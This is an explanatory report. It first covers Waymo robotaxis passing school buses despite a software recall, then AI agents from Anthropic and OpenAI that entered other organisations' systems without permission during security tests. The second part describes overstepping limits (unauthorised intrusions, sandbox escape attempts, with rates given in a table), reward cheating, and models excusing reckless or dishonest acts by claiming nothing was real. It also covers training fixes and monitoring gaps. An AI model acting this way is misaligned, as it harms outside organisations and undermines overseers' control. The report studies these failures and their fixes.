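Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after a software update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the school district counts five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence, because some cars didn't receive the update until 17 November. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after every affected car had received the new software.

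The district's assistant police chief pointed out that about 98% of people cited for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second citation. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because its software drives a whole fleet and so encounters more buses than one person does. But a successful fix should also work in every car at once.

One of those later violations had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, gives preliminary findings on the case of 12 January. The car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", in effect giving the car the wrong label, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.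 Three cars had passed the bus before the question was sent, and six vehicles passed it in all, so people also got this case wrong.

The explanation given in the recall may have been incomplete from the start. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If the first dates from May, it came three months before the software release that Waymo blamed.

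Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data with the district on light patterns and conditions. This is close to gathering counterexamples from real buses, but the company said it was reviewing what it had learned and did not say that it had trained on the data.

In January 2026, Waymo said that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that claim alongside at least four new violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The query is meant to establish what caused the incidents and has not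 yet reached a conclusion.

The repair did not end the error in use, but it may have made it rarer. Suppose there were 20 violations in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 40 in the forty weeks after. Two thirds of the violations would have come after the repair, but the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 1. To know whether the error actually became rarer, we'd need the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period.

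### Agents that went beyond their authorised scope

In 2026, agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Both companies improved isolation and monitoring in response, and also looked for causes in training.

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could do harm. The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was real.

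Many of Anthropic's training environments, the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, are simulations. In them, a model that checks whether its surroundings are real reaches the same conclusion as one that always assumes they aren't. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by claiming that nothing was real. These episodes were concentrated in faulty computer-use tasks, some of which had no intended solution available. Anthropic suspects that such training biases its models towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. However, it did not find a definite cause, and the behaviour became less common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding it.

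Anthropic's earlier tests missed the problem because none of them gave the model mixed signals about what was real during a security exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic had also trained one version of Mythos 5 with a possible remedy, a few early "alignment environments" in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. A second version was trained without them and with a penalty for unnecessary questions to the user. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version because, as with GPT-4o, a clear preference among users outweighed a weak sign of a problem. It now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

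#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic made some of the corrections before it knew about the incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Engineers changed the training environments before resuming so that the model wouldn't learn the same habits again.

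In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after repair. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

An experiment supports this part of the correction. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this model attacked the simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of eight released models did. This shows that environments that reward cheating can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they caused it in Mythos 5.

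Anthropic has since expanded its alignment environments. Solvable tasks always reward the rule "keep trying until it works", and impossible tasks are counterexamples to it. But a model trained only on impossible tasks could learn to give up too easily, so Anthropic had worried that the early environments made Mythos 5 lazy. It no longer thinks they were particularly responsible.

#### What Anthropic observed afterwards

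The table gives results from two kinds of simulated test. In the first, a model can complete a security exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. In the second, a model can't finish an ordinary technical task without trying to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
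| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

On the first test, Mythos 5 did far worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have mostly returned to the earlier level. On the second test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than all the older models.

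Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and they were right. A simulated test contains no counterexample to "this isn't real", so it can't show whether a model would recognise a real system.

Anthropic partly addressed this by replaying records of the real incidents to just before a harmful step and having several models take the next turn. Continuing the Mythos 5 record, Mythos 5 avoided the harmful step about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never avoided it when continuing the record of an internal research model. Each model also took only one turn, in work it hadn't started, and might act differently from the beginning.

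Another experiment provides the best evidence about which part of the correction worked. Anthropic trained a copy of Mythos 5, saved midway through reinforcement learning, with a wider range of alignment environments. Its average score for biased reasoning, which a model graded from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same midpoint, scored about 4.1. The added environments therefore probably help, at least in simulations, but the experiment doesn't show which of them matter. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

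#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that training may have contributed to what the main model did in the incident. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to that model and found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding system had become more frequent and that training had reinforced them. The company's monitoring of models' written reasoning had not covered the evaluations in which the incident took place.

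Impossible tasks also contributed to this incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they put in more effort.

OpenAI is now adding graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training environments teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to keep to their original task and permissions when they find new tools or exposed passwords. The August account gives no results for a model trained this way.

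One reported result came from a change that involved no training. OpenAI's new test measures how often models compromise infrastructure, and the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the test included ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI has also isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, so if later agents behave differently in use, the new training will be only one possible reason.
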